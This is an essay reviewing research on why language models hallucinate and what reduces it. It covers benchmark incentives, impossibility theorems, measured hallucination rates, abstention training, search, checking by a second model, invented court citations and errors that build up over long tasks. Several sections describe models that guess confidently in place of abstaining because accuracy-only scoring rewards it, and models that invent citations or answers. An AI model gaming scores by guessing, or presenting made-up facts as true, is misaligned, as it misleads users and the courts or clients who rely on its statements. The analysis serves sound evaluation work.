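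Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier form of the theorem in 2024 that did not cover prompts or abstentions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that their framework does not define truth, because it counts as a "fact" any statement that the source of the documents could produce. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by dividing texts directly into valid and erroneous ones, but it assumes that someone can tell which are which.

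### Other causes of false statements

Facts that appear only once in the training data can't explain every hallucination. Most books and articles appear many times because authors and publishers advertise them, yet LLMs have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" lists poor models as one cause of errors, meaning models that represent something badly or fit it badly. The language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from only the previous two. Such a model cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same sentence with "He", because both end in "out of". It therefore gets "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time on average, whatever its training data. Replacing the design removed this limit.

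Letter counting is a more recent case. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide most of the letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out in its chain of thought and correctly counted one D. Developers could fix this error without a new architecture.

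Some questions need more computation than any system can perform, such as decrypting a well-encrypted message without the key. A new paradigm would not help with those, but a model could still validly answer "I don't know". Other errors come from questions that differ from the training data. For example, a model may answer incorrectly when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. The training data also contain misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which base models can reproduce. Post-training removes some of these errors.

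### Why the guessing survives post-training

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. On those benchmarks, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining, even when the model is guessing someone's birthday and has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Access to a search engine doesn't change this, because the model still scores better on average by guessing when the search fails.

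Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which LLMs grade answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, an answer that doesn't help may get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

Ranking language models by accuracy alone can favor a model that makes far more errors. Kalai and colleagues report that on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while its GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the rest. When the prompt stated that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed almost every time, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower in the original comparison because it declined to answer so many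 questions.

According to this part of the explanation, current practice is at fault. The arithmetic proves that accuracy scores favour guessing, but whether such scores are the main reason hallucinations persist depends on how much developers rely on them when they train and choose models. Post-training has already reduced hallucination considerably despite these incentives.

### Confidence targets

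The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence target *t* in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its average score is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The table applies this to an answer that has an 80% chance of being right.

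| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

A model with 80% confidence in its answer should respond under the first two targets and abstain under the third. (The first version of the paper misprints the middle penalty as 2, which would imply a 67% target.) The insurer in the cost model gains $20 from a correct decision and loses a net $1,980 on an undetected error. The penalty is 99 times the gain, so the model should hand a claim to a person unless its confidence exceeds 99%.

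Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that several national exams use. The new element is telling the model the penalty in advance, so that it can adjust how readily it answers when uncertain. One model can then score best under every penalty. Without that information, a model that often declines to answer will score best under a high penalty, and one that usually guesses will score best under a low one.

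Kalai and colleagues tested this kind of scoring on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using SimpleQA. They compared each model with a more careful version that produced two answers and abstained if they disagreed. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the careful version did worse for all four models. GPT-5, for example, fell from 0.49 to 0.42. With a stated penalty of 1, it did better for all four, and GPT-5 rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

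Most of that reversal comes from the penalty itself. Even when the prompt did not mention a penalty of 1, the careful version of GPT-5 scored higher than the ordinary version, 0.28 to 0.05. Stating the penalty raised the ordinary version's score from 0.05 to 0.18, so the model adjusted, but not enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four ordinary models scored below zero and would have done better by never answering. The experiment therefore supports the scoring rule for comparing systems, but it did not test whether training under the rule would teach a model to abstain at the right times. Users also rarely state a confidence target, so a model would still have to estimate how much a mistake matters.

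### The diagonal argument

If Kalai and colleagues are right, hallucination results from the training objective and the way models are scored, and developers can change both. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue that no such change can eliminate it. They treat an LLM as any program that returns a text for every prompt, and they assume that each prompt has exactly one correct output. They count an LLM as hallucinating if it gets even one prompt wrong.

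Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor developed to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List the LLMs in a row-by-row table, with a separate row for each stage of each model's training, and list all possible prompts across the top. Then choose the correct answers so that they contradict the table's diagonal. With three models and two possible answers, the table might look like this:

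| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

Suppose the correct answer to each prompt is chosen to differ from the answer given by the model with the same number. Model 1 is then wrong on prompt 1, model 2 on prompt 2, and so on, so every model is wrong somewhere, even if the list is infinite. If there are enough possible answers, the correct answer to each prompt can differ from those of all the models listed so far. Model 3 is then wrong on prompt 3 and every later prompt, and every model on the list makes infinitely many errors.

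The proof is valid, but it chooses the correct answers based on the models' answers. It shows that for any LLM, there is some possible set of correct answers that the LLM fails to match. It gives no reason to think that the correct answers to questions about medicine or tax law form such a set. The proof also covers every computable system, so the limit isn't specific to LLMs.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* restates the argument for all computable LLMs and also describes the correct-answer function as computable. These claims cannot both be true, because a list of every computable function would include the correct-answer function, which would then have to differ from itself. The argument works for a narrower list, such as all programs whose running time grows no faster than some power of the prompt's length. A slower program could then give every correct answer, although it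 would fail on another set of answers constructed to differ from its own.

Xu and colleagues also name practical problems that some LLMs cannot solve in the time they have, such as listing every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet. The number of strings doubles with each extra letter. A model can still avoid giving a false answer to such problems by declining or by calling another program.

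Kalai and colleagues reply to claims that hallucination is inevitable by describing a system that never hallucinates. It has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and it outputs "I don't know" to everything else. It would give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8. This doesn't refute the diagonal theorem, which formally counts any output other than the single correct one as a hallucination, including "I don't know". But Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem for all computable LLMs doesn't cover models with access to outside knowledge. The theorem therefore rules out a system that answers every possible question correctly, but leaves open the possibility of one that states nothing false.

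The database is a poor substitute for an LLM, but it shows that a system can avoid false statements. The remaining question is how many useful answers a system must give up to do so, which the diagonal argument does not estimate.

### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it. They prove that there is a single set of acceptable answers for which every computable language model gets infinitely many prompts wrong. But those prompts can still be very unlikely to come up. For example, a model that got every prompt of more than a billion words wrong would fail on infinitely many prompts, but hardly anybody would ever write one of them.

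They then prove that training can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as desired, given enough good data, a suitable algorithm and some prior knowledge of how long prompts tend to be. Prompt length matters because there are only finitely many prompts below any given length. If nearly all real prompts fall below some length, enough correct examples could in principle cover them.

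The theorem is very general because it assumes nothing about patterns in language, but for the same reason it doesn't guarantee success with any realistic dataset. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ possible strings of 20 words. In practice, LLMs need far fewer examples because language is full of patterns. For facts without patterns, the singleton rate is a better guide because it measures how much the data leave out.

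Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when hallucinations cause practical trouble, we should blame the data or the algorithm, not computability. That seems right. The diagonal theorem supports the plateau argument only by showing that errors never disappear completely. It does not set a minimum error rate for the questions people ask.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* also extends the claim of inevitability to any learning system in an open-ended domain, where nobody can list all the questions in advance. Suzuki and colleagues set part of this problem aside by assuming that the acceptable answers don't change over time. But some answers do change, and no amount of training data would contain the result of an election held after training ends. This limit applies to any system relying on old information, including a person who hasn't seen the news. The system can still look up the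 result or admit that its information is out of date.

### Karpowicz's impossibility theorem

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for the limit inside the model. He pictures an LLM's components as bidders in an auction, each with partial knowledge and each competing to shape the answer. An ideal answer would have four properties:

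- The components report what they know truthfully.
- The answer carries no more confidence than the components supplied.
- Every relevant component contributes.
- The answer is the best that the available knowledge allows.

Karpowicz proves that no way of combining the components can guarantee all four properties when the components compete over a fact they all hold. He proves related results for components that report probabilities and for the transformer. A transformer adds up its parts' scores for each possible next token and converts the totals into probabilities. Under the paper's accounting rule, the combined answer always gets more confidence than the parts supplied, by an amount that depends on how one divides the network.

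In a revised version of the paper, Karpowicz clarifies that these results are conditional and concern confidence, not truth. An answer with "excess" confidence may be correct, and the extra confidence can even be justified. For example, suppose two witnesses give independent evidence on a question that starts at even odds. If one witness's evidence supports a 70% probability and the other's supports 80%, together they support about 90%. Karpowicz also shows that useful reasoning has to break the strict form of the second property, which he considers the wrong thing to enforce for safety.

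Karpowicz's example of a trade-off is similarly mild. A model has information about trade negotiations between two countries but not about how they ended. It could answer with that information and add that it has none about the outcome. Karpowicz counts this as a sacrifice because a user may find it less satisfying than a made-up agreement with a 15% tariff cut. The commercial temptation to make up an answer is real, but the honest answer contains no falsehood.

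The auction and probability results apply to any system that combines partial knowledge in the ways they describe, whereas the transformer result applies only to transformers. None of the three gives a minimum rate of false statements. Karpowicz offers a practical alternative, which is to check that an answer claims no more than the given evidence supports. A program can do this in some cases, but a supported answer can still be false if the evidence is wrong.

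### Breadth against validity

Another group of theorems concerns what a system can learn from valid examples alone. Suppose a program is given the numbers 2, 4, 8 and 16 and has to produce more numbers of the same kind. If it produces only powers of two, its answers will be valid whether the rule is "powers of two" or "even numbers", but it will miss 6 and 10 if the rule is "even numbers". If it produces 6 and the rule is "powers of two", it has made an error.

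Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, and later Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues, studied this trade-off formally. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary of that work, for many broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The restriction comes from the data and the objective, so a different kind of network would face it too.

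Feedback on invalid outputs lets a learner rule out wrong rules. If a teacher marks 6 as wrong, for example, the rule can't be "even numbers". In 2018 Steve Hanneke, Adam Kalai and two colleagues described a learning algorithm that asks a person or another judge whether particular outputs are valid and uses the answers to minimise hallucination. It needs a reasonable number of examples but an impractical amount of computation. Post-training gives LLMs a less thorough form of the same feedback that takes less computation, so the amount of hallucination that remains afterwards has to be measured.

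## How often current models make things up, and what reduces it

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes up-to-date figures on hallucination. Its AA-Omniscience benchmark tests factual recall in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. An LLM-based program wrote the original questions from academic and industry sources. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 private questions, which each model answers once, in its own words and without tools.

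### What the hallucination rate measures

The test sorts responses into correct, incorrect, partly correct and not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a false answer when it fails to give the right one. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 50% gives false answers to half of the remaining 40%, or 20% of all the questions.

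A model's hallucination rate is easy to confuse with the percentage of all questions it answers falsely. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) describes Google's model as hallucinating 4.2% of the time. But that rate covers only the questions the model did not answer correctly, so if it answered half of all questions correctly, it would have given false answers to 2.1% of the total.

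The table gives results for leading models in October and November 2026. "Max" and "high" are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Correct | False | Partly correct or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 65–77% | 14–21% | 9–14% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
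| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives the rates for Opus 5.5 and the two Gemini models, and its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra. The company also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of false ones. Several other entries are calculations from rounded scores. For example, Fable's accuracy of 79% and net score of 67 imply that 12% of its answers were false, and Opus 5.5's net score of 48 implies an accuracy of about 65%. GPT-6.2 Astra is more accurate than Opus 5.5 but less accurate than Fable, whose accuracy ranges from 77% to 79% at its top three settings.

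Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but makes fewer false statements, because it knows more of the answers. A model's rate can rise because it has learned something. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 20. If its next version learns the answers to ten of the questions it used to decline, its rate rises from 50% (20 of the 40 it didn't get right) to 67% (20 of 30), though it still gives 20 wrong answers.

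This affects the company's overall ranking of models, in which accuracy counts for 10% and the absence of hallucination for 5%. If Fable replaced one "I don't know" in every hundred questions with a correct answer, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy but lose 0.14 for hallucination. Most benchmarks have the opposite fault and reward guessing.

The test is also much harder than ordinary use. For the October 2026 version, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and revised those that were ambiguous or wrong. The percentages are useful for comparing models, but they greatly overstate how often a model would get a well-known fact wrong, such as the capital of France.

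The revision may also have stopped some correct answers from being counted as hallucinations. Argon's hallucination rate was 15% on the old questions and 4% on the new ones, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed, from 51% to 50%. A model that rarely guesses seldom hallucinates, so faulty answer keys could account for a large share of the errors counted against it.

### Progress since 2025

When the test came out in November 2025, only three leading models gave more correct answers than false ones. Jackson, Keating and colleagues reported in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) that GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so about 49% of its answers were false. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), GPT-6 Astra answered 63% correctly on the original version of the test in September 2026 and had a hallucination rate of 51%, so about 19% of its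 answers were false.

Most of that improvement came from higher accuracy, which would have cut false answers from 49% to 30% even if the rate had stayed at 81%. The rest came from more frequent abstention.

The hallucination rate has not fallen steadily. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out between those two models, had a rate of 92%. On the revised test, the rate rose from 50% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If a fixed property of the architecture set the rate, it would not vary this much between releases.

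### Why the spread matters

The models in the table are all LLMs pretrained on large amounts of text, but their rates range from 4% to 59%, so nothing they all share can explain the difference. A developer can also change the rate quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on the original test in late 2025, and less than a year later, Google's Argon had a rate of 15%.

A model's hallucination rate can also depend on its effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. Longer reasoning may make the model overconfident in the answer it reaches, although the scores alone aren't enough to confirm that.

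A defender of the plateau argument could object, with some justification, that Argon has no better grasp of the facts and just declines to answer more often. Argon fails to give a correct answer to 52% of the questions, and its accuracy on the original test was five percentage points below that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A low hallucination rate alone also doesn't show that a model is useful. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the current test, at 8%.

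But abstaining doesn't always lose that many correct answers. The fall from 92% to 51% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did not reduce accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Carbon at high effort gives about 12.6 more answers per hundred questions than Argon, and 10 of those additional answers are correct. These models separate the questions they can answer correctly from those they can't, though not perfectly.

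How often a model should decline to answer depends on what it is used for. Per hundred questions, Fable gives 31 more correct answers than Argon and about 10 more false ones. Argon is the better choice if a false answer does more than about three times as much harm as a correct answer does good. In a brainstorming session, a false answer probably does less harm than that. In the insurance example, where a mistake loses 99 times what a correct decision gains, neither model could safely answer questions this hard without having its answers checked.

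The spread is strong evidence that developers can control how often a model guesses, but much weaker evidence about whether they can fill the remaining gaps in what models know.

### Internal signals of knowing

Anthropic's researchers found part of the mechanism that determines whether a model answers a question. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model for its time. They looked for features, patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how these features influence one another.

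One group of features, active by default when a user asks the assistant a question, leads the model to say that it can't answer. If the question names someone the model knows, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features become active and suppress the refusal. When the researchers asked about "Michael Batkin", a name the model did not recognise, nothing suppressed the refusal, so the model declined to answer.

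To test this explanation, the researchers artificially activated the known-entity features while asking the model about Batkin. The model invented an answer, saying that he played chess.

The mechanism can also fail on its own. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he did not write. They suggest that his name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model could not recall a specific paper of his.

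A model's familiarity with a name is only a rough guide to whether it has learned a given fact about it. This may help explain why models make up references so readily, because the author and subject are familiar but the title is not. The study covers one model and a small number of prompts, so other models may work differently. Still, it shows that a transformer can contain a signal related to what it has learned, and that this signal can affect its output. Training could make the signal more precise without changing the architecture.

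### Rewards for abstention

In *TruthRL* (2025), Wei, Yang and colleagues trained models by rewarding "I don't know" less than a correct answer but more than a false one. Across four benchmarks, this cut hallucinations by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers.

The result adds evidence from training that Kalai and colleagues lacked when they argued for confidence targets, since they had tested only the scoring of finished models. It also shows that changing the reward doesn't completely stop models from making things up. The experiment used fairly small open models, and a model can respond to such a reward by declining questions it could have answered.

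Developers rarely publish how they got a commercial model to make things up less often, so nobody outside Google can say how much of Argon's improvement came from rewards like these.

### Web search

A model that lacks a fact can also look it up. *HalluHard* (2026) measured how much this helps in conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, each followed by further turns, and the models must cite sources for their claims. Another model then reads the cited sources in full, including PDFs, and checks the claims against them.

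Web search roughly halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate, from about 60% of cases to just over 30%. GPT-5.2 with search also hallucinated in about 30% of cases.

A model with access to a search engine may still find the wrong page, misreport the right one, or not search at all because it already has an answer that seems good enough. In a conversation, a mistake in an early reply becomes part of the input for later ones, so the model may build on it.

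HalluHard is designed to be difficult, and both models are about a year old. Its figures show that search didn't solve the problem for the models of late 2025, but they don't show how well a model such as Fable 5.2 would do now. They also aren't comparable with the AA-Omniscience rates, which leave correct answers out of the calculation.

Search and abstention work better together than either does alone. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that recognises the limits of its knowledge can pass the right questions to an outside tool. Suppose Argon and Fable search only when they would otherwise fail to give a full answer, and that searching yields a correct answer 90% of the time and a false one 10% of the time. Using the figures in the table, the results per hundred questions would be:

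| Model | Correct without search | False without search | Correct with search | False with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 87 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 93 | 7 |

Argon would overtake Fable despite recalling far fewer facts, because Fable would never check the 12 wrong answers it had accepted. Searching for every answer would avoid this, but it takes longer and costs more. It also wouldn't help with facts nobody has put online.

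### Checking by a second model

Another remedy is to have a model check an answer before a person sees it. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked a model the same question several times and used a language model to group the answers by meaning. If the answers have many different meanings, the model is probably making them up. This check would flag the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai.

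Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the method gave a wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a right one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is good enough to choose which answers a person should review, but not good enough to replace that review. The method also can't detect a false answer that a model gives every time.

A different model might catch such an answer, unless it has learned the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that on one benchmark, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it would be if their errors were independent.

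Hallucination checks are more reliable when the checker can compare a model's output with source documents. HalluHard's judge reads the cited sources, so it doesn't have to rely on its own knowledge. Artificial Analysis takes the same approach to legal work in its Harvey LAB-AA benchmark, which compares each document a model produces with the task's source files. Work that contains a serious hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. A law firm could check its own drafts in a similar way, but the check would miss any errors in the source files.

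### Invented citations in court

Court filings show some of the harm that hallucinations do. Legal researchers such as Damien Charlotin keep public databases of cases in which someone submitted material that an AI system had made up, usually citations to decisions that don't exist. One tracker listed 1,598 such cases in US courts by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier, according to Voss. In one, lawyers submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations, and the court imposed sanctions of more than $110,000.

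The count could have risen eightfold in a year even if models' error rates fell. Many more lawyers, and people representing themselves, now use LLMs. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented citations, so they probably catch a larger share. The count still leaves out inventions that nobody noticed. To estimate an error rate, we would also need to know how many filings people wrote with AI, which the trackers don't record.

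The cases show that a cheap check doesn't help if people skip it. The sanctions in that one case come to about $4,800 for each invented case or quotation. If looking up a citation costs $5 of a lawyer's time, and a court would catch every invention and impose that penalty, checking saves money whenever more than about one citation in a thousand is false. A program connected to a legal database could confirm that each case exists before anyone files the document, though someone would still have to read the case to see whether it supports the argument.

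## Errors that build up over long tasks

A lawyer can look up every citation in a brief, but a longer job gives a model more chances to make a mistake that nobody catches. Yann LeCun, in talks since 2023, has used this to argue that LLMs are doomed. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

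(1 − *e*)^*n*

If *e*, the chance that any given token makes the answer wrong, is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 tokens has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. However small *e* is, a long enough answer will almost certainly be wrong. LeCun concludes that only a major redesign can fix this.

### What the formula assumes

The arithmetic is correct, but it is based on the assumptions that errors are independent and cannot be repaired. The simplest version also allows only one right path to the answer.

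Real errors tend to cluster. If 1,000 errors fall at random across 1,000 answers, about 370 answers will have none, but if they all fall in the same 100 answers, 900 will have none. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, found clustering when it ran GPT-5 several times on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks and failed every time on another third.

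Correcting mistakes makes a bigger difference. Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of turning a right answer wrong and a 1% chance of turning a wrong answer right. The chance of being right then settles at about 91%, however long the text gets. A reasoning model can correct an earlier mistake in its chain of thought, and an agent can run a test and fix what failed. Some mistakes can't be fixed, such as deleting a database that has no backup.

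A problem can also have many correct answers. A program can work with different variable names, and a proof can use different intermediate steps. LeCun's diagrams show a tree of correct answers, but the formula still gives every token the same chance of leaving it. In practice, most tokens carry little risk of error, and some reduce it. A reasoning model that uses 9,000 extra tokens to check its work is usually more likely to be right, although the formula implies that it will almost certainly be wrong.

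The formula does fit a long chain of steps in which every step matters and nobody checks any of them. It would fit equally well if a person or a robot did the same job, so it isn't specific to systems that write one token at a time.

### Whether accuracy holds up from step to step

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw the optimistic conclusion from the same mathematics that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the number of steps it can complete with a success rate of *s* is ln *s* / ln *p*. At a success rate of 50%, a model can complete 69 steps if its accuracy per step is 99%, 138 if it is 99.5%, and 693 if it is 99.9%. A benchmark of short tasks would show the rise from 99% to 99.9% as a gain of less than one percentage point, even though the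 model could finish tasks ten times as long.

This requires accuracy to stay the same throughout the job, so the researchers tested whether it does. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. In each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task needs no outside knowledge or planning, so a failure means the model did not carry out simple instructions correctly.

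Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on the first turn. But accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy had fallen somewhat even when all the earlier answers were correct, which suggests that length alone lowers accuracy. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this second effect "self-conditioning", and it also occurred in larger models.

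A likely cause of self-conditioning is pretraining, which teaches a model to continue text in the same manner, and a page with several wrong sums probably contains more. But when Qwen3 models used chain of thought, their accuracy at turn 100 hardly depended on earlier mistakes. Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in one turn. Without it, even very large models managed only a handful, while GPT-5 with reasoning managed more than 1,000. These reasoning models are also transformers, so the architecture does not make self-conditioning unavoidable.

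*How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how errors grow with the number of deductions in a chain. Models received a list of equalities between variables and had to determine whether two of the variables must be equal. For example, deducing *a* = *c* from *a* = *b* and *b* = *c* has depth two. The largest problems had 144 variables or more.

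Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3.2 was wrong 4.4% of the time at depth one, about 58% at depth two and about 85% at depth three. Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, so the depth-three result is much worse than chance, though the paper calls it near random. The right answer was always "yes", because two variables joined by a chain are always equal, so V3.2 must mostly have answered "no" when it didn't find a direct link.

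DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was wrong 0.04% of the time at depth three and 0.78% at depth seven, so its error rate roughly doubled with each extra step. LeCun's formula, which assumes that each step has the same independent chance of error, predicts that a rate of 0.04% at depth three would rise to about 0.09% at depth seven. The measured rate was about eight times higher. A rate of 0.04% is only four mistakes in 10,000 questions, so exactly how fast errors grew is uncertain. R1 also made more mistakes when it answered ten questions about the same list in one conversation than when it answered one question per list.

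Zheng and colleagues take the results as evidence that reasoning extends the range of solvable problems but doesn't stop errors from building up. That is fair for R1. But across the settings with 144 variables, the worst error rate was about 3.4% for R1 and about 1% for two newer reasoning models, GPT-5-mini and V3.2 with its chain of thought on. With it off, V3.2's worst rate was above 90%.

### Voting on every step

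One remedy for errors that build up over a long task is to make each step much more reliable. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that also features in a dispute about whether LLMs can reason. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

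The system uses a fresh call of the model for each move. Each call includes the current position, the previous move and a strategy that the researchers wrote, but not the rest of the history, so old mistakes can't influence the model. The system repeats the call for the same move until one answer leads every other by *k* votes. It discards answers that are badly formatted or unusually long, since these are more often wrong. It then applies the winning move and starts on the next.

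Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, votes are independent, and every wrong vote goes to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

The table shows what this gives for a model that is right 99% of the time.

| Lead needed (*k*) | Average votes per step | Expected errors in 1,048,575 steps | Chance of no errors |
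|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10,486 | practically zero |
| 2 | 2.04 | 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | 3.06 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 4.08 | 0.01 | 99% |

Each additional vote cuts errors about 99-fold. Going from *k* = 3 to *k* = 4 raises the cost by only a third. Cutting errors tenfold through pretraining alone would take hundreds of thousands of times as much compute. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model without a built-in chain of thought. It got more than 99% of single moves right, and with *k* = 3 the system completed the whole puzzle without an error.

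Voting only works against errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If the model usually gave the same wrong answer on one step in every 10,000, about 105 steps in the puzzle would be affected, and a larger *k* would only make those errors more certain. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this kind of failure in mathematics, science and programming problems. In "committed failure", a model settles on a wrong approach early and may repeat it in every sample, so agreement between samples looks like confidence. In "persistent uncertainty", the model remains uncertain throughout and its answers disagree, so voting can help. The paper's account correctly predicted the pattern of uncertainty in 20 of 23 combinations of model and test.

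The work must also be divisible into separate steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, the current position contains everything needed to choose the next move, and that move has one right answer that a program can compare across votes. The researchers also supplied the strategy, which is often the hard part of a job. Software design allows many acceptable choices at each stage, so the votes might split between several good ones. It may also take weeks to discover that an early choice was bad.

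METR's definition of a long task excludes work that splits easily into separate parts. It counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Some of these tasks may still contain parts that a system can split off and vote on, but someone has to identify those parts first.

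### The half-life model

METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled human takes to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. The agent usually works several times faster than a human, so one with a 27-hour horizon would usually spend much less than 27 hours on a task of that length.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that success may fall as tasks get longer because an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute the task would take a human. Its 50% horizon would then be a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom with a constant chance of decaying. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one task would have a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens, and it implies that agents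 rarely recover from their mistakes.

For a required success rate *p*, the model predicts a horizon of

*T*₅₀ × ln *p* / ln 0.5

where *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon. METR's highest reported figure for a public model is 27 hours. An agent with that half-life would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 8.7 hours, 99% of the time on tasks of 23 minutes, and 99.9% of the time on tasks of a little over two minutes. The insurer whose model had to be 99% accurate to work unchecked could not give it much more than a 20-minute job.

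METR estimates 80% horizons as well as 50% horizons, so we can check part of the prediction. Ord gives both figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5. METR (2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and its analysis implies an 80% horizon of a little over one hour.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, half-life model | 80% horizon, METR |
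|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
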